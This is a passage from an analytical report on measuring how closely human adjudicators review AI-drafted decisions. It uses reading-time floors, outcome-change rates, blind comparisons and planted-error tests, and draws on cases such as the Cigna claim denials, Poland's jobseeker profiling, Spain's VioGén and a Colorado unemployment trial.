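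Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His chambers normally put every opinion through several levels of review, including citation checks, but someone had placed an early draft on the docket before it was reviewed.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi gave a similar account of an order dated July 20, 2025, which temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. Saxena (2025), in *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*, reported that the order misquoted state law and mentioned people who were not part of the case. According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant," and his chambers had posted an early draft that had not gone through the usual checks. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight." The defendants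 asked the court to clarify the order, and a corrected version replaced it three days after the original.

By both accounts, the review process never began, and neither letter mentions whether the judge had read the draft before it went out. These cases therefore differ slightly from a judge glancing at an AI draft and signing it, but the parties likewise received binding orders that nobody had checked. Both chambers had a review policy, but these orders bypassed it. An agency's written procedures are similarly weak evidence that an adjudicator reviewed a particular decision.

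The lawyers found the errors without an edit statistic because they knew what their clients had said, could look up the cited cases, and had a reason to do so. A worker who appeals a benefit denial without a lawyer has the same reason but may not know how to check a citation. Errors of this kind could therefore last much longer in benefit decisions than in a securities case.

Two known cases cannot show how often judges issue unchecked drafts, because they are only the cases that someone noticed. Both judges also removed the faulty orders from public view, which makes such errors harder for outsiders to study, although court clerks keep copies.

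Both judges have since tightened their procedures. Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. The printouts are evidence that someone at least retrieved the cases. Interim guidance issued on July 31, after both orders, recommends that court staff independently verify everything an AI tool produces (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025).

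### A reading-time floor

Where a system records how long an adjudicator had a draft open, an agency can compare that time with the least a reader would need:

minimum reading time = words in the draft ÷ words read per minute

At 240 words a minute, reading a 2,000-word draft once takes 8 minutes and 20 seconds, not counting time to open exhibits or look up statutes. Ten pages of exhibits at 300 words a page would add 12 and a half minutes.

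The assumed reading speed is close to the 238 words a minute used in the Melbourne emergency department study. Reading speeds vary, and an adjudicator may skip standard paragraphs. If 400 of the 2,000 words are a notice of appeal rights, the minimum reading time falls to 6 minutes and 40 seconds. An agency that wants to question an individual's work should assume a fast reader. Even at 600 words a minute, which for most people would be skimming, the full draft takes more than three minutes. At the original assumed speed, a referee could read only 720 to 1,200 words in the three to five minutes that a Nevada official once gave for a referee's check.

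For Harris County, the floor is less damning than the dates suggest. The findings in Dexter Johnson's case ran to about 22 pages. At 300 words a page, a judge could read them in under half an hour, so a same-day signature left plenty of time to read them. Checking them against the testimony would take much longer. In the case with the four-day hearing, if people spoke for five hours a day at 150 words a minute, the transcript would contain 180,000 words and take 12 and a half hours to read. A judge who first saw the 169 findings on the day of signing could have read them, but could not also have reread the testimony in a normal working day.

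### Seconds per claim at Cigna

The best-known use of timing evidence concerns health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the insurer Cigna denied payment for certain tests and procedures. A system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") compared the code for each treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considered the treatment necessary. When the codes did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, known as a medical director, who had to sign the denial.

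Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

ProPublica did not explain how the average in the records was calculated, but another of its figures allows a rough check. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards, and one doctor's showed 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022. If that doctor had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, each claim would have received an average of just under 10 seconds. Given those hours, this upper limit depends only on the number of denials. Former Cigna doctors confirmed what the scorecard numbers meant, and Cigna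 did not answer detailed questions about them.

Cigna disputed the story from the start, telling ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) added that PxDx was simple software for matching codes rather than AI, that it covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it operated only after patients had received treatment. In a separate statement, the company said it paid 94 percent of these claims automatically.

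After patients sued, Cigna said in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate, but it did not offer another. In the report, which both sides filed with the federal district court for eastern California, Cigna also wrote that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

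At 240 words a minute, a doctor can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, which is too few to take in the items on Cigna's list separately for each claim. But a doctor who knows the policy on vitamin D tests might reasonably look once at a batch of 50 claims that all lack a qualifying diagnosis. If so, the doctor reviewed the claims as a batch, and the average time per claim makes the work look more careless than it was. It is unclear whether Cigna grouped its batches this way.

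In March 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered health plans that promised a decision by a medical director. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he held that Cigna could not satisfy that promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He also reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not oversee the algorithm. At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish how long the doctors had actually taken.

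He dismissed a separate claim for unpaid benefits because, according to Cigna's summary of the ruling, the patients could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage. A hurried denial can be correct, but the one that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received from Cigna for a $350 vitamin D test was wrong. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so most errors like this one would never have been discovered.

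The Cigna doctors had no long draft to read, and checking two codes takes far less time than checking a benefit decision, so their 1.2 seconds is not a benchmark for referees. An agency can still use the same method of comparing recorded time with the time the task requires. The method works better for referees because the agency can start its estimate of the required time from the decision's word count.

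### What short and long times can show

If the recorded time is below the floor, the adjudicator did not read the whole draft in that session. They may have read it on paper, for example, or in an earlier session that the system recorded separately. An agency should add up all the sessions for a case and ask about printed copies before it draws a conclusion. If nothing else accounts for the reading, a time such as 40 seconds for a 2,000-word draft is stronger evidence than an unchanged text, because an adjudicator may read a good draft in full and find nothing to edit.

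The share of decisions below the floor is more informative than the average time per decision, which can mislead in either direction. If a doctor spends a fifth of a second on each of 990 claims and 100 seconds on each of the other ten, the average is 1.2 seconds, even though ten claims received real attention. If a referee spends an hour on one draft and one minute on each of five others, the average is almost 11 minutes, comfortably above the floor for a 2,000-word draft, even though the referee rushed five of the six decisions.

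A long review time is much weaker evidence that the adjudicator read the draft than a short one is that they didn't. A draft can stay open on a screen while the adjudicator answers the phone or eats lunch, and anyone who knows that the agency checks for a nine-minute minimum can wait that long before signing.

In the Harris County files, some judges who took weeks to sign a draft seem to have been no more careful than those who signed quickly. The prosecutor's draft in Medina's case dates from April 2008, and the judge signed it at least a month later with the misspelled name still in place. In Steven Butler's case, the appeals court sent the findings back for reconsideration because the state's psychologist had agreed to stop evaluating death row prisoners for intellectual disability. The trial judge had about 11 weeks to reconsider them. The prosecutors' new draft removed the word "credible"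 from references to the psychologist's affidavit in at least 19 findings but still relied on it, and the judge signed the draft unchanged.

Knowing what an adjudicator looked at is more useful than knowing how long they spent in total. In the invented warehouse case, a referee who never opened the employer's phone log could spend 20 minutes on the draft, well above the floor, and still sign the wrong finding about absences.

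## How often officials change the proposed outcome

An adjudicator who checks drafts against the case file will sometimes find that one reached the wrong result. The outcome-change rate measures how often the signed decision has a different result from the draft:

outcome-change rate = cases whose final disposition differs from the draft's ÷ all cases with a draft and a final decision

The rate of changed outcomes excludes corrections to the findings, law or reasoning that don't change the result, so it can't be higher than the rate of substantive revision. But it includes the changes that matter most to claimants, and governments have some figures for it from older systems that score people or recommend an action.

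### Denials that become grants, and grants that become denials

Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 benefit decisions, of which 700 are denials and 300 are grants.

| | Adjudicator denies | Adjudicator grants | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft denies (700) | 665 | 35 | 5% |
| Draft grants (300) | 3 | 297 | 1% |

The adjudicators changed 38 results, or 3.8 percent. They were five times as likely to overturn a drafted denial as a drafted grant, a difference the overall rate doesn't show. The tool may be too strict, or the adjudicators may check denials more closely because claimants appeal them.

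The rate of changes in each direction should be calculated as a share of the drafts that proposed the outcome being changed. Dividing both counts by all 1,000 cases would give 3.5 percent and 0.3 percent, which more than doubles the apparent gap only because the tool drafted more denials.

Comparing the share of grants before and after review cannot replace counting changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In this example the share rises from 30 to 33.2 percent. If the adjudicators had instead changed 30 results in each direction, the share would have stayed at 30 percent even though 6 percent of claimants got a different result.

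### Cases with several issues

One unemployment appeal may ask why the worker left, whether they were available for other work, and whether they must repay benefits. An agency can count the share of cases in which any result changed or the share of individual issues that changed. If issue *i* changes with probability *pᵢ* and the changes are independent, then:

share of cases with a change = 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₖ*)

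Suppose each case has three issues, and adjudicators change the proposed outcome on each issue 2 percent of the time. If changes on different issues are independent, 5.9 percent of cases contain a change. If the changes all fall in the same cases, the figure is 2 percent. An office whose appeals raise more issues will therefore tend to report a higher rate by case, even if its adjudicators review each issue in the same way as adjudicators elsewhere.

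Software can count these changes reliably only if the draft stores the result of each issue in a data field separate from the prose. The field should record what the claimant receives, because "affirmed" means a denial if the claimant appealed a refusal and a grant if the employer appealed an award. The system also has to save the field before the adjudicator opens the draft. Otherwise, an adjudicator who asks the tool for new drafts until one has the result they want will appear to have accepted its recommendation.

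When a tool gives advice on each legal requirement, researchers can see even smaller changes by officials. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues) describes a tool for California debt cases in which the person sued has usually not responded. Court staff must check several requirements before the court enters judgment for the company that bought the debt. The tool marks each of seven requirements as satisfied or not and quotes the evidence from the filings. The researchers tested it in a simulation and planned a year-long study at the court before any permanent use.

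Suppose the tool marks both the debtor's address and the date of last payment as unsatisfied. A reviewer finds the address in an exhibit and overrules that mark, but the date still blocks the judgment. The reviewer has corrected one of the seven marks without changing the outcome of the case.

Worledge and colleagues also provide a measure of human disagreement on the same questions, which most deployed systems lack. Law students labeled 200 cases, with three students per case, and the researchers graded the tool against the majority answer.

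| Requirement | Students disagreed | Tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 15% | 14% |
| Request matches the complaint | 9% | 7% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 8% | 6% |
| Debtor's address | 4% | 11% |
| Chain of ownership | 3% | 8% |
| Agreement to the debt | 1% | 4% |
| Sworn declaration | 0% | 2% |

A perfect reviewer would overrule the tool as often as it was wrong, so the expected rate of changes ranges from 2 percent for the sworn declaration to 14 percent for the payment date. The tool was wrong about the payment date roughly as often as the students disagreed about it, so some of those errors may be arguable. The students rarely disagreed about addresses, so the tool's mistakes there should be easier to recognize. A reviewer who almost never changed an address mark would be more worrying than one who seldom changed a payment date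 mark.

The students disagreed on fewer than 6 percent of marks on average, but if their disagreements were independent, they would have differed on at least one requirement in about a third of cases. Experienced court staff might disagree less.

### Rates from systems in use

Some courts and arbitration bodies already have tools that draft decisions. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Brazilian courts building their own generative AI for core judicial work, and Chinese software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments.

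The American Arbitration Association's international arm, AAA-ICDR, launched its "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who agree to have their case decided on documents alone. The tool drafts an award, which a human arbitrator edits and signs. *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) gives no figure for how often arbitrators changed the result, but it was written only a month after the launch.

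Only the institution and its arbitrators could compare the draft award with the final one, because the parties could not see the draft. But the parties could check the tool's summary of their claims before the tool drafted the award, and any mistakes they corrected would not reach the draft. A low rate of changed outcomes might therefore reflect the parties' checking more than the arbitrator's.

Three government systems do have figures, but none of them drafts a decision.

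| System | What it produces | Share that officials changed | Counted out of | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's profiling of the unemployed | One of three categories | Under 4% | Categories assigned | In use 2014–2019 |
| Spain's VioGén | Score for the risk of repeat domestic violence | 5% | Cases scored | 2014 study |
| U.S. immigration risk assessment | Recommendation on detention or release | 3.5% | 339,478 people it recommended detaining | Fiscal years 2022–2023 |

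Polish job centers used a formula to sort unemployed people into three groups with different rights to training and other help. A caseworker filled in 16 of the 24 answers, the software recommended a group, and the caseworker made the final choice. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, the system put 2 percent of people in the first group, 65 percent in the middle group and 33 percent in the third. People in the third group could not join the regular job programs, so moving someone to the middle group could make a large difference. Caseworkers changed the recommended group in under 4 percent of cases, but this figure combines changes in every direction, so it is unclear whether they were mostly giving people more help or less.

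The rate at which caseworkers changed the proposed outcome probably also understates their influence. Some chose answers that would produce the category they wanted, then accepted the computer's recommendation. An agency could detect this only by keeping the earlier answers and the category those answers produced.

Police in Spain enter a woman's answers to a questionnaire into VioGén, and the resulting score helps determine how much protection she receives. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers could raise the score by hand but, according to a 2014 study, kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. An entry in the AI Incident Database likewise describes the other 5 percent as increases. The 95 percent rate therefore provides little or no information about scores that officers thought were too high.

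Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites the same study to argue that the law should require independent audits of systems like VioGén, because Spain's audit rules for automated decisions cover only decisions made without human involvement. At one point it misreports the finding as 95 percent of officers leaving the score unchanged, but the study measured the share of scores that officers changed. If every officer changed one score in 20, the rate would still be 5 percent even though no officer accepted every score.

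These figures describe an older version of VioGén. In January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul of the system after questions about its effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

**United States.** Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk assessment to help decide whom to detain. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, which covers a 2024 report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, reports that ICE released 11,754 people against the tool's recommendation. This count excludes people whom ICE detained after the tool recommended release. It also excludes the third of detained people for whom ICE failed to run the assessment.

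Officers' general agreement with the tool is poor evidence that its advice was good. An earlier audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) found it ineffective at determining whom to release. It is also unclear whether officers were right when they departed from its advice. In a sample of 266 releases that went against that advice, they had not sufficiently justified 190.

### When a low rate needs an explanation

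A tool that only just met the 90 percent standard in Nevada's contract would seldom produce fewer than 80 or more than 120 wrong drafts in 1,000. If referees changed the outcome in only 30 of 1,000 cases, the tool might be better than the contract required, or many of its errors might not affect the outcome, as when it cites the wrong statute for a correct denial. If neither is true, the referees are missing errors.

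Going by Norris's figures, Canadian refugee judges would depart from a consistently sound draft roughly 7 percent of the time. The three government rates are all lower, even though Poland and Spain had more than two categories, which left more room for disagreement. But sorting jobseekers is a very different task from deciding refugee claims, so this comparison is a reason to look more closely at the Polish and Spanish systems but not enough to draw a conclusion about them.

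Poland's own records provide a better test. The ministry first tuned the formula to put 20, 60 and 20 percent of people in the three categories. It later changed these targets to 15, 70 and 15 percent, and estimated that this would move more than 10 percent of the unemployed to a different category. If each person had one correct category, anyone who moved must have been in the wrong one under at least one version of the formula. The two versions' error rates therefore add up to more than 10 percent, and the worse version was wrong for more than 5 percent of people.

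Caseworkers who openly corrected fewer than 4 percent of categories under that version would have missed at least a fifth of its errors. The share they missed was probably much larger, because this calculation treats everyone whose category stayed the same as correctly placed. However, the law's vague criteria may have allowed more than one reasonable category for many people, which would weaken this argument. Caseworkers may also have fixed some errors by adjusting the answers, without leaving a correction on record.

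Comparing how often officials change outcomes under different workloads is another way to test the review. The AI Incident Database entry reports that Spanish officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked. The formula is no more accurate on busy days, so a drop in changes would suggest that officers were checking less. Eticas treats this finding cautiously, and busy periods may bring different cases or hastier answers to the questionnaire. An agency that assigns cases at random could test this more reliably by comparing the same adjudicators' outcome-change rates in their busiest and quietest weeks.

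Officials may change very few outcomes even when people propose them, so the AI is not always the cause of a low rate of changes. At the California court that Worledge and colleagues studied, the plaintiff asks for a judgment and the court decides whether to grant it. In a random sample of 100 requests, the court rejected none for failing the requirements the researchers checked, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. If staff normally caught half of such defects, the chance of missing all six would be 1.6 percent. The files averaged 55 pages, and staff may have had as little as four minutes for each.

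If an agency introduced AI drafts at a court like this and then found that adjudicators almost never changed the proposed outcome, it might wrongly blame the tool for a habit that already existed. An agency whose staff attorneys now draft decisions should measure, before it switches to AI, how often adjudicators change the outcomes those attorneys propose.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

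The outcome-change rate also depends on how much work a change requires. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies fixed rules to recommend which immigration case staff should act on next. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information regulator on a request for documents about the tool, the Home Office said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones.

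Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained documents about IPIC, found that officials had to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. Officials may also have been generally encouraged to reject recommendations, but they would still have had to write an explanation each time, so this requirement probably has more effect than the encouragement.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool does. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations on bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC only recommends which cases to prioritize, and the ICO accepted this.

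The Home Office's account of IPIC does not give a rejection rate. Even a published rate would not show how often officials changed the outcome, because clicking "accept" does not carry out the recommended action. Staff must still enter it in a separate casework system. Measuring how often outcomes change would require comparing each recommendation with what officials did next.

A simple model shows how extra work can lower the rate. Let *q* be the official's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *B* the value they place on reaching the right result, and *c* the cost to them of the extra work. With two possible results, rejecting is worthwhile only if:

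*qB* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*B*, which means *q* > ½ + *c* ÷ 2*B*

If accepting and rejecting take equal effort, the official rejects any recommendation that seems more likely wrong than right. If rejecting takes extra work, and avoiding that work matters to the official 40 percent as much as getting the right result, the official rejects only when more than 70 percent sure that the recommendation is wrong.

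Suppose an official reads 100 recommendations and thinks that three are 90 percent likely to be wrong, four are 60 percent likely to be wrong, and the rest are probably right. The official rejects all seven doubtful recommendations if rejecting takes no more effort than accepting, but only the first three if rejecting requires extra work. The outcome-change rate then falls from 7 to 3 percent, even though the official reads every file just as carefully and reaches the same view of it. If the official's estimates are accurate, the requirement also causes slightly less than one additional wrong decision per 100 cases.

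Poland's system had the same imbalance, because caseworkers had to justify a choice only when it differed from the computer's. In Nevada, a referee's disagreement sets off an investigation. With a text draft, an adjudicator who changes a denial to a grant also usually has to rewrite the findings and reasoning that supported the denial, while one who agrees can just sign. Adjudicators may therefore change outcomes less often with drafting tools than with scoring tools, even if they have the same doubts about both.

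Agencies should keep requiring officials to explain rejections. In the ICE audit, nobody could judge whether officers had been right to depart from the tool when they had not properly explained why. It would be better to ask for the same short explanation for acceptances and rejections, such as the piece of evidence that most supports the result. Asking for reasons in a random tenth of acceptances would take less time, but it would leave about nine-tenths of the difference in effort between accepting and rejecting.

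An agency can measure how much its form affects the outcome-change rate by requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting the proposed outcome in a random half of cases, and only for rejecting it in the other half. Draft quality would be about the same in each half, so a large difference in the rates would come from the form. The agency would need about 460 cases in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 7 and 3 percent.

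## Controlled experiments on reviewers of AI drafts

An agency can't tell from live records why its adjudicators changed many or few drafts. In an experiment, researchers choose which adjudicators get an AI draft, and outsiders can judge the results without knowing who or what wrote them. The experiment closest to AI-drafted decisions took place at Colorado's unemployment agency, where Magesh and colleagues tested a drafting tool on closed claims.

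### The Colorado trial

The tool drafted the follow-up questions that a Colorado adjudicator sends when a worker and an employer give different accounts of why the worker left. One language model read the claim and suggested topics, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift." The adjudicator chose from these topics and could add instructions, and a second model then wrote the questions. Each question appeared in its own text box, and the adjudicator could edit, delete or add questions.

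Eight adjudicators each received ten claims a week. They used the tool one week and worked without it the next, in random order. Because everyone worked both ways, one unusually thorough person could not skew the comparison. All the claims had begun as resignations, and none of the eight had worked on them originally. The trial produced 788 questionnaires, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

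Six people from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim and judged which would be better to send to a real recipient. They did not know which versions involved AI.

| Versions compared | Raters' preference | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI, or adjudicator alone | No clear preference | 750 |
| Adjudicator with AI, or AI alone | Strongly for the adjudicator with AI | 202 |
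| AI alone, or the questionnaire originally sent | AI 54%, original 31% | 90 |
| Adjudicator alone in the trial, or the questionnaire originally sent | Trial version 56%, original 26% | 105 |

Adjudicators used the AI's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and replaced it almost entirely 1 percent of the time. In the remaining cases they changed part of it, and the second row of the table suggests that their changes made it better. A preference as strong as the one in that row would very rarely arise by chance.

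Some of the improvement may have come from guidance adjudicators gave the tool before it wrote anything, rather than from their edits. They chose the topics and could write instructions, and the AI-only versions may have lacked that guidance.

The tool did less well in the experiment in the first row. Edited AI drafts were no better than what the same adjudicators wrote unaided, and they took about as long, with an average saving of four seconds that could easily be chance. The adjudicators brought the drafts up to their own usual standard, which used up the time the tool had saved. This result gives little reason to buy the tool, but it is good evidence that the adjudicators really reviewed the drafts.

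### What the adjudicators reported

All eight adjudicators said it was important to edit and refine the drafts, yet they left 22 percent of them unedited. These findings are compatible because someone can believe in editing and still find that some drafts need none. But an agency could not have estimated that share from the survey alone.

The survey was also unreliable on speed. Half of the adjudicators believed the tool saved them time, but the logs showed almost no saving on average. Asking officials whether they read drafts carefully would be even less reliable, because anyone who honestly answered "no" would be admitting to misconduct.

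Self-reports did help explain the results. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find topics they might have missed, and the logs show they asked 1.1 more questions per questionnaire when they had it. They were also the two whose work improved with the tool. An agency could use a survey to learn where a tool helps, but it needs logs to learn how often people change what the tool writes.

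### How far the trial carries over

The 22 percent figure is a poor benchmark for referees who sign decisions, because a questionnaire is much easier to review than a decision. The questionnaires in the trial averaged about four questions, which a person can read in well under a minute, so reviewers had no reason to skip any. A bad question usually leads to another round of correspondence, whereas a bad finding of fact can make someone lose their benefits. Reviewers of questionnaires also have no disposition to reverse and no statute to look up.

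The participants were not a random sample either. They took part because they were interested and available and managers selected them, and they worked without backlog pressure. As the last row of the table shows, even the questionnaires they wrote without AI were much better than those the agency had originally sent on the same claims. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been more expert than the average adjudicator, had better working conditions during the trial, or taken more care because researchers were watching. If either of the last two explanations is right, the same people would probably leave more drafts unchanged on an ordinary busy day.

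The trial was also short. Each adjudicator committed to at least five weeks, which leaves little time for the gradual shift into habit that Senator Daly feared in Nevada. The tool ran on a small open model because claimants' data could not leave the agency's secure system. A stronger model would probably write drafts that need less editing.

The comparisons show that editing helped on average, but not whether adjudicators chose the right drafts to leave alone, because an unchanged draft has no edited version to compare it with. Raters could instead compare the unchanged drafts with the questionnaires that two other adjudicators completed for each claim without the tool. If the unchanged drafts did as well in this comparison as the edited ones, the adjudicators had picked out the good drafts. Clearly worse results would mean that they had let weak drafts through.

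### Physicians whose edits did not help

A simulation from Google shows that experienced reviewers can edit heavily without improving the draft. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, an AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. An overseeing physician read the transcript, edited the drafts, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation. For comparison, a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of early-career doctors did the same interviewing and drafting.

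The overseeing physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. They did not know whether a person or a machine had written each note, and they were instructed to act as though they would be responsible for the patient. They reported that about 40 percent of the sections needed edits likely to matter clinically.

Independent physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after editing. Of the AI's 60 scenarios, editing improved the diagnosis in 4, worsened it in 13, and made no difference in 43. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5 percent of the time, so editing may have done harm, but the evidence is weak. The results for treatment plans were similar but less pronounced, and editing did not make the notes more accurate or readable.

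The same physicians did better when editing drafts written by people. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 12 of the 60 scenarios when an early-career doctor had written the note, and in 10 when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant had. The AI's diagnoses were better to begin with, so the physicians had fewer errors to fix and more chances to make a good diagnosis worse. This is the problem of needless changes, which *f* represents in the change-rate formula.

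Physicians often shortened the AI's long notes by cutting the passage that justified the diagnosis. This may explain some of the damage, since raters who saw the shorter version had less reason to find the diagnosis convincing. Referees who shorten a long draft run the same risk, because a decision without its reasons is easier to challenge on appeal even when the result is right.

The physicians were also working in an unfamiliar system with patients they had never met, so the simulation probably underestimates what doctors can do in their own clinics. An official who decides claims on paper is in much the same position, but a Nevada referee knows more about the case from having held the hearing.

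### What blind comparison adds to edit counts

The Colorado adjudicators and the physicians both changed drafts often and believed that their changes mattered. Blind raters preferred the edited version in Colorado but found little or no improvement in the physician simulation. This difference did not appear in the edit counts or the reviewers' own beliefs, so a blind comparison is useful for estimating whether edits improve a draft.

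Experiments on reviewers of AI drafts have to include the unedited draft in the comparison. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: from scratch, by editing an AI draft, or by telling the AI what to change. Other doctors in the group rated the answers blind and found both kinds of AI-assisted answer more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than answers written from scratch.

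The surgeons who could edit the AI's draft directly changed only 34 of 144 drafts, so more than three-quarters of the "edited" answers were the AI's own text. The raters never saw the untouched draft beside the edited one, so the study doesn't show whether the 34 edits improved anything.

With direct editing, the surgeons spent an average of 27.9 seconds per answer. They averaged 50.2 seconds on the answers they changed, so they must have averaged about 21 seconds on the 110 they left unchanged. Those drafts were about 357 characters long, or roughly 60 words, which takes about 15 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. On average, then, the surgeons had time to read each draft once and think about it for a few seconds. Times varied a great deal, so they may not have read some of the drafts at all.

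At least some of the unchanged drafts contained advice the surgeon would not have given. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The surgeon would have told them to wait two weeks, but left the advice in because it was "not completely wrong." That draft would be classed as accepted in a count of edits, and a blind rater might well accept it too, since the surgeons disagreed about such details. For a benefit decision, the equivalent is a finding that the adjudicator would have put differently but could defend.

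For decisions, a useful experiment would have raters compare three versions of the same case: the untouched draft, the signed decision, and a decision by an adjudicator who worked without AI. Comparing the draft with the signed decision shows what review added. Comparing the signed decision with the one made without AI shows whether the whole process does as well as the one it replaced. Raters also need the case file, or they will tend to reward the more fluent text. They should judge the result, the findings, the law and the reasoning separately, because otherwise they could prefer a signed decision for its style even if it repeats a factual error from the draft, such as a wrong date.

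If raters truly prefer the signed version in 60 percent of the pairs where they have a preference, an agency needs only about 194 such pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. Unchanged drafts don't count toward that total, so an office that signs most of its drafts untouched would have to collect many more cases.

Blind comparison of drafts and final decisions still gives only an average, and it can miss errors that appear in both. If the draft cites a repealed statute and the adjudicator doesn't notice, the final decision contains the same error, and a rater looking for differences between the two may miss it as well. Measuring how many errors get past review therefore requires drafts with known errors.

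### How a planted-error test works

A planted-error test starts with drafts that two experienced adjudicators have checked against the file and found sound. Someone then adds a single error to some of them. The reviewer handles all the drafts as usual, and the results are scored by someone who does not know the reviewer. The scores give the catch rate for the altered drafts and the false-correction rate (*f*) for the unaltered ones.

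The clean drafts matter as much as the drafts with errors. A reviewer who rewrites every draft would have a perfect catch rate, and only the clean drafts would show that some of those changes were unnecessary.

The choice of errors largely determines the score. A misspelled name tests proofreading. To test how well reviewers check the decision itself, a tester should use errors like the tool's own, which in Nevada's trials were wrong statutes and overlooked documents. In the invented warehouse case, a tester could change the number of unexplained absences from one to three, which a reviewer can catch only by opening the employer's phone log. Another draft might leave out a doctor's letter that excuses the absences, which is harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

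Experiments also need scoring rules, because an agency that counts any change to a flawed draft as catching the error will overrate its adjudicators. A reviewer who corrects the finding but leaves the denial that depended on it has caught the error but not followed it through. Changing the result for a reason unrelated to the error doesn't count as catching it.

A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of an adjudicator's catch rate. If an adjudicator catches 15 of 20 errors, or 75 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 51 to 91 percent. The adjudicator could plausibly be missing anywhere from about one in eleven errors to about half of them.

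| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 51% to 91% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 65% to 83% |
| 150 of 200 | 75% | 68% to 81% |

Comparing two reviewers is harder. If one catches 15 of 20 errors and the other catches 10, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in five between two equally careful reviewers. Twenty errors each are too few to rank reviewers, although they are enough to identify someone who catches only two.

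The false-correction rate is just as uncertain, and even a low rate can add more errors than review removes. An adjudicator who changes none of 40 clean drafts could still have a true false-correction rate of almost 9 percent. Suppose the true rate is 5 percent, the catch rate is 75 percent, and 4 percent of live drafts are wrong. In 1,000 cases, the adjudicator would then correct 30 wrong drafts and introduce errors into 48 correct ones.

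### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Airport security has run tests of this kind for years, using a method called threat image projection. Software on the X-ray machine adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of an ordinary passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system reveals that the image was artificial. The system logs both catches and misses, so supervisors get a detection rate from normal working shifts. Real bombs are too rare to use for this measurement.

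Its second purpose is to give screeners something to find. People who search for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. Someone who has looked at a thousand harmless bags expects the next to be harmless, gives up the search sooner, and needs stronger evidence before raising an alarm. An adjudicator whose last 50 drafts were sound is in the same position.

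Part of the effect is quite rational, and signal detection theory shows how large it can be. Take a reviewer who would catch 84 percent of wrong drafts and needlessly change 16 percent of right ones if half of all drafts were wrong. Suppose this reviewer knows how common errors are, wants to get as many cases right as possible, and never loses any ability to tell good drafts from bad. As errors become rarer, the best policy is to demand more evidence before changing anything:

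| Drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | Right drafts changed | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

In the last row, the review lowers the error rate only from 2 percent to 1.8, even though the reviewer has not been careless. Boredom and time pressure would lower the catch rate further.

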